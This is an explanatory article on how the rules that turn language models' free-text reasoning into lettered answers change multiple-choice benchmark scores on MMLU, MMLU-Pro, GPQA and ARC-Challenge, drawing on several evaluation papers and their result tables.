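# From Free-Text Reasoning to a Lettered Answer: How Answer Extraction Changes Multiple-Choice Benchmark Scores

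## How does a model's free text become a multiple-choice score?

Multiple-choice benchmarks are fixed sets of exam-style questions that researchers use to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each question has a few lettered options, one of which, the keyed answer, counts as correct. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model chose the keyed answer. Most current models write out their reasoning before they choose, sometimes at great length, so the evaluator has to work out from that text which letter the model chose. Evaluators call this step answer extraction, and the rule they use for it affects the score.

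### The benchmarks

ARC-Challenge is the oldest of the main science benchmarks. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) collected 7,787 science questions from school tests, mostly for ages 8 to 13. The Challenge set contains the questions that two simple programs both got wrong. One program searched a large body of web text for the answer, and the other measured which words tend to occur together.

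MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), is broader, with questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Many came from free practice exams. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder successor in *MMLU-Pro*. They removed the MMLU questions that more than four of eight smaller models answered correctly, added harder problems from other sources, and had GPT-4-Turbo write extra wrong options so that most questions had ten options.

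GPQA contains graduate-level science questions written by domain experts, and includes a main set and a more difficult subset called Diamond. Skilled non-experts with free use of the internet spent over half an hour per question but scored only 30.4% on the main set and 22.1% on Diamond (Yan, Sawada and Goyal, 2025, *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities*).

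| Benchmark | Questions | Options per question | Expected score from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 2,590 (1,172 in the test set) | 3 to 5, average 4.0 | about 25% |
| MMLU | 15,908 (14,079 in the test set) | 4 | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | up to 10, average 9.47 | about 11% |
| GPQA Main | 448 | 4 | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4 | 25% |

The strongest models now score close to the maximum on some of these tests. The top entry in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* ranking stood at 95.45% on September 1, 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. Another benchmarking firm, Artificial Analysis, removed MMLU-Pro from its composite index in January 2026 and GPQA Diamond in September, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Small errors in reading models' answers matter more when scores are this high. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of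 95.45% means nine were marked wrong, and misreading a single output changes the score by half a percentage point.

### From prompt to score

Artificial Analysis's prompt contains the question, the options on lines marked A) to D), and an instruction to end with a line such as "Answer: A". Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* page describes shuffling the options by a calculation on the question's text, so that they appear in the same order in every run.

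The model then generates text until it stops or reaches a length limit. If the output is cut off mid-reasoning, it may contain no answer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems with a limit of 256 tokens (word fragments) and again with 1,024. At the lower limit, 59.2% of the responses were cut off and accuracy was 51.55%, compared with 93.18% at the higher limit.

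Artificial Analysis then extracts the answer with a program that uses regular expressions, or regexes, which are search patterns for text. The first pattern matches "Answer:" followed by a letter, with some allowance for bold and italic marks. If that fails, the program tries eight more patterns in a fixed order, including a letter inside a mathematical box, the words "answer is B", and a lone letter at the very end. If a pattern matches several times, the program takes the last match, because models sometimes correct themselves.

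Other evaluators use different lists of patterns. Wang and colleagues looked for "answer is (X)" first and for "Answer: X" only if that failed. *ABCD* (2026) attributes a further pattern to the MMLU-Pro approach that takes the last standalone letter from A to J anywhere in the output. The parser in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) starts with letters at the beginning of the last five lines. It needs an exception for the phrase "A: Let's think step by step", where the A presumably stands for "answer".

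Sometimes no pattern matches, and the evaluator needs a fallback rule for these parsing failures. Wang and colleagues picked a random option, which is correct one time in ten on a ten-option question. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used 200 GPQA questions and counted every parsing failure as wrong.

The program then compares the extracted letter with the answer key, records a 1 or a 0, and averages over the questions. If the model answered each question several times, the program must also combine the repeats. According to *Scoring & Metrics*, the widely used open-source evaluation program lm-evaluation-harness scores only the first repeat by default. The program doesn't check whether the key is correct, and keys contain mistakes. The expert review for MMLU-Pro found 350 incorrect answers among the questions that came from MMLU.

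Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, put the procedure into symbols. A model *f* receives a question *q* with its set of options *C* and produces an output

*t* = *f*(*q*, *C*).

An extraction rule *s* turns that output into an option, *s*(*t*). Over *N* questions, with *kᵢ* for the keyed answer to question *i*, the accuracy is the mean number of matches:

Acc(*f*, *s*) = (1/*N*) · Σᵢ **1**[*s*(*tᵢ*) = *kᵢ*],

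where the bracketed term is 1 if the extracted option equals the keyed answer and 0 if it differs or is missing. Accuracy is thus a function of two things, the model and the rule. A leaderboard that lists only the names of models leaves the second one out.

### Scoring the letters' probabilities

Early evaluators of MMLU could do without extraction. A language model works by assigning a probability to every token that might come next. Hendrycks and colleagues ended each prompt with "Answer: ", read off the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to A, B, C and D at that point, and took the highest as its choice. GPT-3 did not have to write anything. (For UnifiedQA, a model that returns text, they picked the option that shared the most tokens with the output, an early case of matching words to options.)

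The method takes little compute, and because one letter always scores highest, it produces no parsing failures. It is still in use. lm-evaluation-harness's *Concepts & Architecture* distinguishes a "multiple_choice" task type, which computes a log-probability for each option, from "generate_until", which collects free text and passes it through filters such as a regex before scoring.

These probabilities are measured at only one position in the text. Immediately after "Answer:", a model that reasons in writing has not yet produced any reasoning, so the letters' probabilities reflect the answer it would give without it. This mattered little for MMLU in 2024, when Wang and colleagues reported that written reasoning hurt models' performance on that benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, however, written reasoning raised GPT-4o's performance by 19%, and a scoring method that cannot take the reasoning into account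 misses that gain. Molfese and colleagues state that letter-probability scoring cannot handle free text or step-by-step reasoning.

First-token scoring can be unreliable for chat models even when they reason very little. The most likely first token of a reply may be "The" or "Sure", which leaves little probability for the answer letters. The top-ranked letter may then differ from the answer the model goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two in instruction-tuned models and found that the first-token method badly misrepresented the written answers and was more sensitive to prompt format than they were.

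The mismatch can be very large, but it is not inevitable. Verma tested Qwen3-14B on a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions. The model scored 77.20% when it wrote an answer and a program parsed the text, but 21.10%, below chance, when the program read the letters' probabilities at the first position of a chat-style reply. The same kind of letter scoring gave 75.80% with a plain prompt and five worked examples, so the low score came from a chat format that did not put the letter where the program read the probabilities. The gap between generating and letter scoring was smaller for two other models, at 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B.

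### Extraction and projection

Take an invented question. Half a kilogram of water warms from 20 °C to 80 °C; how much heat does it absorb, if each kilogram needs 4.2 kJ per degree? The options are A) 42 kJ, B) 126 kJ, C) 168 kJ and D) 252 kJ. The temperature rises by 60 degrees, so the keyed answer is B. Suppose a model sees all this and writes:

> Heating through 80 degrees would take 168 kJ, so at first glance the answer is C. But the water starts at 20 degrees and rises by only 60, which takes 0.5 × 4.2 × 60 = 126 kJ. Answer: B. A quick check of the units confirms this.

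Any human reader would say that the model chose B. Three rules already in use give three different letters:

| Rule | Text that it matches | Letter returned |
|---|---|---|
| "answer is X", the first pattern for MMLU-Pro | "the answer is C" | C |
| "Answer: X", Artificial Analysis' main pattern | "Answer: B" | B |
| Last standalone capital letter | the article in "A quick check" | A |

Each of these rules works on outputs in the expected form, and this output differs only because it includes the model's reasoning and adds a remark after the answer. On ten-option questions, a rule can mistake the pronoun "I" for an answer letter, just as it can the article "A". *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) prints a real output, from Qwen3-32B, whose extracted answer also changes with the rule.

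All of this is extraction, in which the model is given the options and picks one, and a rule identifies its choice. A model given only the question may work out 126 kJ and stop. Its reasoning trace, the text it wrote on the way to its answer, then contains no letter to extract, so something else has to decide which option the trace supports. That step is projection, and the model or rule that does it is the projector. Yan and colleagues, for example, give a language model the trace and the options without the question.

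The match is trivial when the model arrives at 126 kJ. If it had taken the rise to be 50 degrees, it would have arrived at 105 kJ, which is not among the options. In what evaluators call a forced choice, where the projector must pick an option anyway, it would pick the nearest figure, 126 kJ, and the wrong trace would get full credit. Extraction can be checked against the letter the model chose, but in projection the model chose no letter, so the recorded option is the projector's judgement of the model's text.

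### An accounting identity

An evaluation procedure can err by refusing credit to a correct trace or by giving credit to an incorrect one. Three quantities keep track of this:

- *a*, the free-response accuracy, is the share of traces whose own conclusion is correct, judged without the options.
- *s*, the recovery rate, is the share of correct traces that the procedure assigns to the keyed answer. (This *s* is a plain number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the extraction rule *s*(*t*) above.)
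- *g*, the false-credit rate, is the share of incorrect traces that the procedure nevertheless assigns to the keyed answer.

Every trace that earns credit is either correct or incorrect, so

score = *a*·*s* + (1 − *a*)·*g*.

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any model and any procedure. As an invented example, suppose a model writes 100 traces, 60 of them correct, and the procedure has *s* = 0.95 and *g* = 0.10. The procedure credits 57 of the 60 correct traces and 4 of the 40 incorrect ones, for a score of 61%. It scored seven traces wrongly, but the result is only one point above the true 60% because the three correct traces it missed nearly offset the four incorrect ones it credited. A score close to *a* is therefore poor evidence that the procedure scores individual traces correctly.

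A weaker model with 20 correct traces out of 100 and the same two rates scores 27%, because the procedure credits 19 correct traces and 8 incorrect ones. The weaker model gains seven points where the stronger gained one because it produces more incorrect traces that the procedure can credit by mistake. The true gap of 40 points shrinks to 34. Whenever two models share the same *s* and *g*, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by *s* − *g*, here 0.85. If the rates differ between models, the gap can also widen, or the models' order can reverse.

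Fallback rules also affect the score through *s* and *g*. Choosing a random letter after a parsing failure gives credit to some correct traces and some incorrect ones, so it raises both rates compared with marking every failure wrong. In projection, near misses such as the 105 kJ trace can raise *g* further.

Statisticians have long used the identity for imperfect tests, such as a medical test that misses some sick people and wrongly flags some healthy ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes it as *p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*) and traces the resulting estimator to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Here *p* is the observed score, *θ* is *a*, the test's sensitivity *q*₁ is *s*, and its specificity *q*₀ is 1 − *g*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to accuracy figures produced by a language model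 judge. In practice the evaluator knows only the score at first and has to estimate *s* and *g* from a sample of outputs whose correctness is already known.

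## How far can the score move when only the extraction rule changes?

In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Hwiyeol Jo and colleagues measured the effect of the extraction rule by applying several rules to answers from the same five openly available reasoning models. Three are versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The other two, R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen3-8B, are from DeepSeek. The models answered MMLU questions in lm-evaluation-harness, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per output. An output counted as wrong if the rule found no answer in it.

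### Five rules on MMLU

| Rule | What it accepts | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| strict-match | "The answer is …", "The answer: …" or "The final answer: …" | misses every other wording |
| flexible-extract | a letter in parentheses, such as (B) | misses bare letters |
| instructed-format | a field such as "answer": "C", which the prompt asks for | misses answers from models that ignore the request |
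| answer-is-correct | a longer list of phrases, such as "correct answer is B" or "B is correct" | matches remarks inside the reasoning |
| last-extract | the last single capital letter from A to D | matches letters that are not answers |

Jo and colleagues adapted strict-match and flexible-extract from lm-evaluation-harness and wrote answer-is-correct and last-extract as improved versions. If a pattern matched several times, they used the last match. For instructed-format, they also added a sentence to the prompt, so the models wrote different text. Scores under that rule may therefore differ from scores under the other four because of the added sentence as well as the pattern.

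The order of the three Qwen3 models changed with the extraction rule. From highest to lowest score, it was 8B, 32B, 14B under strict-match; 8B, 14B, 32B under flexible-extract; and 14B, 32B, 8B under answer-is-correct. The 14B also came first under last-extract. Small changes can reorder these models because their scores are close. When each model got its own best rule, the 14B scored 83.8% and the other two scored 82.1%. (The paper is less reliable on the two DeepSeek models. Its text ranks R1-Llama-8B above R1-Qwen3-8B under answer-is-correct, but its tables imply the opposite, by more than 12 points.) Molfese and colleagues cite earlier work, from 2024, in which changing the answer selection method also altered a leaderboard's order.

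### A wider spread on MMLU-Pro

Jo and colleagues then repeated the test on MMLU-Pro. They added lm-evaluation-harness's built-in rule for that benchmark, which looks for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J. The scores, in percent, were:

| Rule | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strict-match | 15.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 | 6.8 | 10.9 |
| flexible-extract | 47.1 | 47.1 | 47.2 | 38.0 | 41.3 |
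| instructed-format | 45.8 | 59.5 | 52.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 |
| answer-is-correct | 64.2 | 65.2 | 68.4 | 37.6 | 53.5 |
| last-extract | 62.0 | 63.4 | 66.8 | 42.2 | 45.3 |
| built-in rule | 64.6 | 69.4 | 72.1 | 43.3 | 58.3 |

Qwen3-32B's score ranges from 15.3% to 72.1%, a gap of almost 57 points. The rules that produce the lowest and highest scores both look for the words "answer is". As printed in the paper, strict-match requires "The" with a capital T and returns nearly the whole rest of the line, so it extracts just the option from "The answer is B." but a long clause from "The answer is B because …". The built-in rule accepts the phrase anywhere and returns only the letter. These details probably explain most of the gap.

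An evaluator who read a few outputs would drop strict-match, so the full range overstates the uncertainty in a carefully run test. A sensible evaluator might choose any of the three best rules for Qwen3-32B (answer-is-correct, last-extract and the built-in rule). Scores under these three rules span 2.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 5.3 for Qwen3-32B and 13.0 for R1-Qwen3-8B. The choice of rule also changes the gap between models. R1-Qwen3-8B leads R1-Llama-8B by 15.9 points under answer-is-correct and by 3.1 under last-extract.

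Some of the spread in MMLU-Pro scores may come from extraction rules that did not fit the benchmark. The patterns in the paper's appendix accept only A to D, while most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options. If the correct answers are distributed evenly over the letters, a rule limited to A to D cannot score much above 40%. The answer-is-correct rule scored 68.4%, which suggests that the researchers widened at least that pattern, but the appendix does not give a wider version.

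A rule that works with one prompt may also do badly with another. When Jo and colleagues tried Artificial Analysis's extraction rules in their own setup, Qwen3-32B scored 63.0%, compared with the 79.8% Artificial Analysis had published. Those rules match the ending that Artificial Analysis's own prompt requests. The 4,096-token limit may have lowered the reproduced score too.

### How a pattern finds the wrong thing

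Most of the extraction rules failed on one Qwen3-32B output reproduced in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*. The output ended with "the correct answer is:" followed by a LaTeX box containing the text of an option without its letter.

- strict-match found nothing.
- answer-is-correct failed to recognise the final line because of the markup, and took an answer from the model's earlier reasoning.
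- instructed-format returned the boxed text, which is not a letter and so matches no key.
- last-extract returned C, which was a unit of measurement in the option's text.
- flexible-extract returned the right option.

Models often answer with an option's text. On other MMLU questions, they wrote "Merton" or "fornix" when the evaluator required a letter. A person who sees the options can match these answers to their letters, but a pattern that searches for letters cannot.

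Questions that ask for the exception cause a different error. Suppose a question asks which gas is NOT a noble gas, with argon as option A and nitrogen as option B. A model might check the options in turn, write "argon is a noble gas, so A is correct", and conclude that the answer is nitrogen. A rule that looks for "X is correct" returns A instead of B. Jo and colleagues list this as a known weakness of extraction rules, many of which search the reasoning for the option described as correct.

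The score can also depend on whether the rule takes the first match or the last. Taking the last match helps when a model corrects itself but hurts when it keeps writing after its answer. Papers do not always make clear which they used. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tests small models as judges of other models' answers, which first have to be extracted. One appendix describes a search from the end of the response, so that the final choice overrides earlier deliberation, but in another the parser takes the first letter from A to D. To reproduce the scores, a reader would have to look at the code.

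### Three rules on one frozen set of outputs

Verma isolates the effect of the extraction rule most cleanly, by generating one set of outputs and scoring the same text three times. The model was Qwen3-8B and the benchmark was GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 school mathematics problems with numerical answers.

| Rule | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
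| Number after the marker "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Number after "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign; otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The marker rule lost 33 answers compared with the last-number rule. In some of those responses, the model kept writing after the marker or put the final value somewhere else. The third rule did much worse because its patterns also matched intermediate steps, which contain many equals signs.

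The marker rule fails by missing answers. The third rule almost always returns something because it falls back on the last number, so nearly all of the 472 answers it lost compared with the last-number rule must be wrong picks. Accepting more wordings lowered the score here, whereas on MMLU-Pro answer-is-correct beat strict-match by about 53 points for Qwen3-32B. A looser rule misses fewer answers but picks more wrong ones, and whether the score rises or falls depends on how the model writes.

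Verma's result comes from one author's test of one model on mathematics problems with numerical answers. A solution to a mathematics problem contains far more stray numbers than a multiple-choice answer contains stray letters, so the 36-point spread can't be used to predict how far scores would move on MMLU or GPQA. The extraction rules did cause the entire spread, however, because all three scores came from the same text.

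Jo and colleagues found an even wider range on GSM8K. Qwen3-32B scored 3.3% under strict-match, 33.3% under flexible-extract and 89.6% under answer-is-correct, which they had adapted to handle numbers and currency signs.

### Traces that stop at the length limit

In the MMLU runs by Jo and colleagues, between 2.8% and 6.8% of outputs reached the length limit while the model was still reasoning, mostly because it had begun to repeat itself. The researchers scored these unfinished outputs separately, using the best rule for each model:

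| Model | Share of outputs unfinished | Rule | Correct | Wrong answer | No answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8% | answer-is-correct | 37.1% | 32.2% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.9% | answer-is-correct | 33.8% | 22.6% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.2% | last-extract | 42.1% | 53.6% | 4.4% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 6.7% | flexible-extract | 26.6% | 65.7% | 7.8% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | answer-is-correct | 25.5% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

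The split between missed and wrong answers depends on the type of rule. The phrase rule found nothing in 31% to 55% of the unfinished traces, but more than half of the answers it did find were correct. The two letter rules nearly always returned a letter, but more than half of all their results were wrong. For R1-Llama-8B, 29% of the letters returned were correct, only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The letters in those traces were probably options that the model was still evaluating.

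For finished traces, we have to infer from the rules how many failures are missed or unusable answers and how many are wrong letters. The strict-match rule accepts so few wordings that its low scores must come mainly from answers it missed or returned in an unusable form. The last-extract rule fails mostly by returning wrong letters, since nearly all answers to a lettered question contain a capital from A to D.

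Unfinished traces account for only a small part of the spread on MMLU. Even for R1-Qwen3-8B, unfinished traces in which the rule found nothing make up under 4% of all outputs (55.3% of 6.8%). A tighter token limit can lower scores far more. In Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on GSM8K with an eight-token limit, which cut every response short, and 92.04% with a 512-token limit, which cut 3.0% short. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed only seven of the 1,319 answers, none from wrong to right.

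Those runs had the model's reasoning mode switched off. With it on and a limit of 256 tokens, every response used up its tokens on reasoning before reaching an answer, and accuracy was 8.4%. The extractor presumably found those correct numbers in the unfinished reasoning. A limit that suits short answers can therefore be too low when reasoning is on, and make the model look incompetent.

### Asking the model again

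Jo and colleagues propose Answer Regeneration, which calls the model a second time with its reasoning mode off. The input is the original prompt, then everything the model wrote the first time, then "Answer:". The evaluator then compares the probabilities of the option letters, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with GPT-3, but here the letters come after the reasoning and can reflect it. This again avoids parsing failures, and a model that wrote "fornix" instead of a letter can supply the letter itself.

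On MMLU, the method beat the best pattern rule for every model:

| Model | Best pattern rule | Answer Regeneration | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 87.1% | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.8% | 85.0% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1% | 83.3% | 1.2 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 64.8% | 68.8% | 4.0 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 77.6% | 80.7% | 3.1 |

On MMLU-Pro, the method's gain over the built-in rule ranged from 0.3 points for R1-Llama-8B to 8.1 points for R1-Qwen3-8B. On GSM8K, though, Qwen3-8B scored lower with the method (91.1%) than with answer-is-correct (91.9%).

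Some of these gains could be false credit, so the higher scores alone do not show that the method extracts answers more accurately. The researchers also point out that the Qwen3 models now rank by size, which they consider more plausible. That is weak evidence, since matching expectations doesn't show that a method is accurate. Their human check is stronger evidence. They hand-labelled the answers given in 300 outputs on which the pattern rule and the second call disagreed, and the second call matched the human label far more often. However, they reported no results for the traces that are hardest to interpret, those that reached no definite answer or named several letters.

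The second call also includes the question and the options, so the second model could work out its own answer instead of extracting the one in the trace. To test how much the choice of second model matters, Jo and colleagues gave the same traces to eight models. Scores for Qwen3-32B's traces ranged from 84.2% to 87.4%. The score was 86.9% when the second model was Gemma-3-1b-it, which has only a billion parameters. A model that small could hardly reach that score on MMLU from its own knowledge, so most of the answers must have been in the traces.

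The choice of model for the second call mattered more for the weakest model, R1-Llama-8B. Its traces scored 68.8% when it made the second call itself and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B made it. Qwen3-8B may read the traces better, or it may correct some of the mistakes in them; the scores alone don't show which. Jo and colleagues recommend using the same model for both calls because they consider giving a final answer part of what the test measures.

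They also acknowledge that the extra call takes computing time, that the method can miss probability assigned to variants of the answer letter, such as one in bold, and that some regenerated answers differ from the answer stated in the trace. This last problem matters most for unfinished traces, where there may be no stated answer to recover. The new letter is then the model's best guess given its partial reasoning. Whether it should count depends on whether the benchmark is meant to test what a model can work out or what it finishes within the limit.

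### What evaluation programs do now

Common evaluation programs leave much of the choice of extraction rule to the user. In lm-evaluation-harness, which the research group EleutherAI maintains, each task's settings specify the extraction patterns, and users can add their own filters, according to EleutherAI's *custom metrics and filters*. Users can also switch a single task between multiple choice and free generation by adding a suffix to its name, according to EleutherAI's *prompt formats*. So two people can run a task of the same name and score it differently.

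Since July 2025 the program has also had an option to remove the reasoning before scoring (EleutherAI, *lm-eval 0.4.12*, 2026). If the user specifies the correct end-of-reasoning marker for each model, this should prevent errors like the one in the Qwen3-32B example, where a rule took its answer from the reasoning.

NVIDIA also distributes OpenAI's simple-evals, a small collection of benchmark scripts. NVIDIA's *simple_evals* lists more than one version of GPQA Diamond, including one with its own extraction patterns, so a score described only as "GPQA Diamond, simple-evals" is ambiguous. In NVIDIA's own evaluation software, the multiple-choice scorer looks for "Answer:" and a letter. The documentation's example for ten-option questions supplies a wider pattern by hand. Without that wider pattern, an evaluator running MMLU-Pro could miss every answer from E to J.

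Inspect, a program from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), pairs a component that presents the lettered options with a scorer made for them. The component turns step-by-step reasoning off by default, and UK AISI's *Solvers* advises users to write their own scorer for complex outputs. Reasoning traces would often count as complex outputs.

Some researchers now combine the patterns with a language model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with the same companies' APIs on nine benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge and MMLU. For most of the multiple-choice tests, GPT-4o-mini read each response and returned a letter or "NONE", with the patterns as a fallback. This procedure, with variants for the other tests, scored all but 71 of 102,048 responses. The researchers excluded those 71 from the accuracy figures.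 In a hand check of 1,280 results, 98.7% matched the procedure's output.

Relying on the patterns alone would have been risky. The first one in the printed list accepts "answer", then a space or colon, then any letter. Applied as printed to "The answer is B", it returns the "i" of "is". The pattern written for that sentence is third in the list, so the first has already matched by then. This error would rarely affect a score here because GPT-4o-mini's reading takes precedence, but many evaluators use only patterns.

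Extraction and scoring rules also change between versions of a program. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists several scoring changes to Inspect in October 2026. One update made the program reject blank options, which had shifted the answer letters. Another fixed two text-matching scorers that gave full marks when the expected answer became empty after clean-up. A third changed where the prompt text goes in questions with images, and its entry includes a warning that baseline scores may shift when users rerun a test.

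## Does requiring XML tags or another fixed format solve the problem?

Many of the errors described so far arise because evaluators use a pattern to search the model's reasoning for the answer. They can avoid these errors by telling the model where to put its letter. This works well for some models, but one widely used model left out the required letter on more than a quarter of GPQA questions. Researchers also disagree about whether requiring a format makes models reason worse.

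### A tag for the letter

Yan and colleagues wrote a prompt of this kind for their ordinary multiple-choice tests. It tells the model to reason step by step, state its choice, and reply only in a given XML format. XML is a way of marking up text in which a named tag opens and closes each part. The prompt ends with an outline of the reply. One pair of tags encloses the reasoning, and after it comes

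`<PickedAnswer>X</PickedAnswer>`

with a note that X is the letter of the correct option. Once the model has finished, a regular expression searches for the opening and closing tags and returns what stands between them. A pattern such as `<PickedAnswer>\s*([A-D])\s*</PickedAnswer>` would do this. It allows spaces around the letter and accepts only A to D.

A model is unlikely to write that tag by accident. Stray letters in the reasoning, like those in the water-heating example, don't matter because they are outside the tag. But the pattern finds nothing if the model runs out of tokens before it reaches the tag, leaves the tag out, or fills it with an option's text instead of its letter.

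An evaluator who controls the software that runs the model can also enforce the format with constrained decoding. At each step, the program sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the rest. Yan and colleagues asked for their format but did not enforce it.

### Parsing failures under three prompts

Yan and colleagues ran six models on GPQA Diamond using three setups: the unmodified lm-evaluation-harness, the harness with extra formatting and parsing instructions, and their own tag prompt. The table shows the percentage of outputs that yielded no answer letter.

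| Model | Harness | Harness with added instructions | Tag prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 34.34 | 16.16 | 29.29 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 44.95 | 19.19 | 5.56 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 4.55 | 0.51 | 3.54 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 3.54 | 0.51 | 1.52 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.39 | 100.00 | 0.51 |

The tag prompt helped Gemma a great deal and Llama very little. For Llama and two of the Qwen models, the harness with added instructions produced fewer failures than the tag prompt. Llama's results on GPQA Main were similar (29.02%, 13.84% and 26.79%), so the pattern is not a quirk of the smaller set. The paper's appendix describes the tag method's failure rate as near zero, but the main text notes that Llama is an exception and suggests that length may be the cause. If Llama's outputs were cut off before they reached the tag, rewording the tag would not have helped.

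Llama could fill in the tag when it had less to do. In the researchers' two-stage procedure, a second call only matches a finished reasoning trace to an option and puts the letter in the same tag, which it is told never to leave blank. On GPQA, every one of these calls gave an answer that could be parsed, even when Llama matched its own traces. Llama's difficulty therefore seems to come from producing long reasoning and a required ending in one output.

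Phi-4 failed for a different reason. Yan and colleagues ran the harness without a chat template, which adds special markers to a prompt to show where each turn begins and ends, as in the conversations used to train chat models. Phi-4 is very sensitive to a missing template and tended to return nothing. Extra formatting instructions could not fix this, and the failure rate rose to 100%. With the right template and the tag prompt, only one of 198 outputs failed.

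These parsing failures lowered the scores. Phi-4 scored 4.0% with the plain harness, the lowest of the six models, and 58.1% with the tag prompt, the highest. Gemma rose from 14.6% to 30.3%. Qwen 2.5-14B, which had no parsing failures under either prompt, scored 42.4% with the harness and 41.4% with the tag prompt. Since the tag prompt did not improve the score of a model whose answers could already be parsed, the large gains elsewhere suggest that it helped mainly by making answers parseable.

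### When the format leaves out the reasoning

A fixed format can lower scores if it makes the model less likely to reason. Molfese and colleagues tested eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 MMLU questions that experts had rechecked. One prompt let the models answer however they liked. Another told them to answer in the exact form "Answer: [label]". The researchers extracted the letters with xFinder, a language model trained to pick out the answer stated in a text. On science and mathematics questions, the models scored 2.5 points higher with the first prompt. The gap was 1.7 points across all subjects, and the two prompts gave similar scores on humanities questions.

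But the free answers were harder to extract. The researchers compared each extraction method with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 100 when agreement is perfect. For regex patterns, kappa was 97.9 with the fixed format and 90.7 with the free prompt. For the larger of two xFinder models, it was 98.4 and 95.8.

The gap of 2.5 points probably reflects more than the format. The fixed-format prompt asked for the answer line and nothing else, so it also discouraged reasoning. A third prompt asked for reasoning first and then the same answer line. Averaging the published ARC-Challenge scores of the eight models allows a comparison of all three:

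| Prompt | Score with regex patterns | Score with xFinder |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 70.3% | 73.4% |
| Answer line only | 70.5% | 71.8% |
| Reasoning, then answer line | 71.9% | 75.0% |

The prompt that required both reasoning and a fixed line did best, so leaving out the reasoning probably matters more than requiring the line. The extraction method also affects the comparison. The free prompt beats the fixed format by 1.6 points with xFinder but loses by 0.2 with patterns, because the patterns miss more of the free answers. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, adding reasoning to the fixed format appears to lower the score by 4.2 points with patterns but raise it by 2.5 with xFinder.

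Requiring an answer line did not guarantee a usable answer once the models also had to reason. Among 250 outputs per prompt, annotators found no valid answer in 29 from the reasoning prompt, 16 from the free prompt and 5 from the answer-line prompt. Of those 29 outputs, 10 had reached the 512-token limit and 11 contained conflicting answers. In one conflicting output, the model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe, which was option A, but ended with "Answer: B. Africa". Pattern matching would extract B from that line, but a person can't tell which option to count as the model's answer.

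### Do format demands hurt reasoning?

Researchers have argued since 2024 about how requiring a format affects a model's reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared three levels of strictness, from strictest to loosest: a mode that makes the model write JSON, a structured data format that programs can read; an instruction to use a format; and a free answer that is converted afterwards. Stricter formats tended to hurt reasoning more, while converting a free answer changed the scores very little. On classification tasks, strict formats could help. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode on DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis dataset, perhaps because the mode limited the answers it could give. A multiple-choice science question involves both reasoning and picking from a fixed list, so these results don't settle how requiring a tag affects GPQA scores.

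Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested this directly on GPQA Diamond. Their XML format resembles that of Yan and colleagues, with a reasoning tag followed by an answer tag. They ran it both as a request and with constrained decoding. When an output did not parse, they fell back on a regex, so a correct letter in broken XML could still count. The table shows how each model's score changed, in percentage points, with any separate thinking mode switched off. (The researchers could not enforce XML on the last two models.)

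| Model | Free-form score | XML requested | XML enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 52.0% | −7.4 | −7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6% | −2.7 | −6.4 |
| OLMo 3.1-32B | 53.7% | −1.5 | −4.0 |
| OLMo 3-7B | 43.3% | −3.9 | −8.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 22.9% | +1.7 | −2.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 53.9% | +1.5 | −9.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 47.0% | +0.5 | −10.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58.1% | −4.4 | −16.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.1% | +2.2 | – |
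| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.7% | +1.2 | – |

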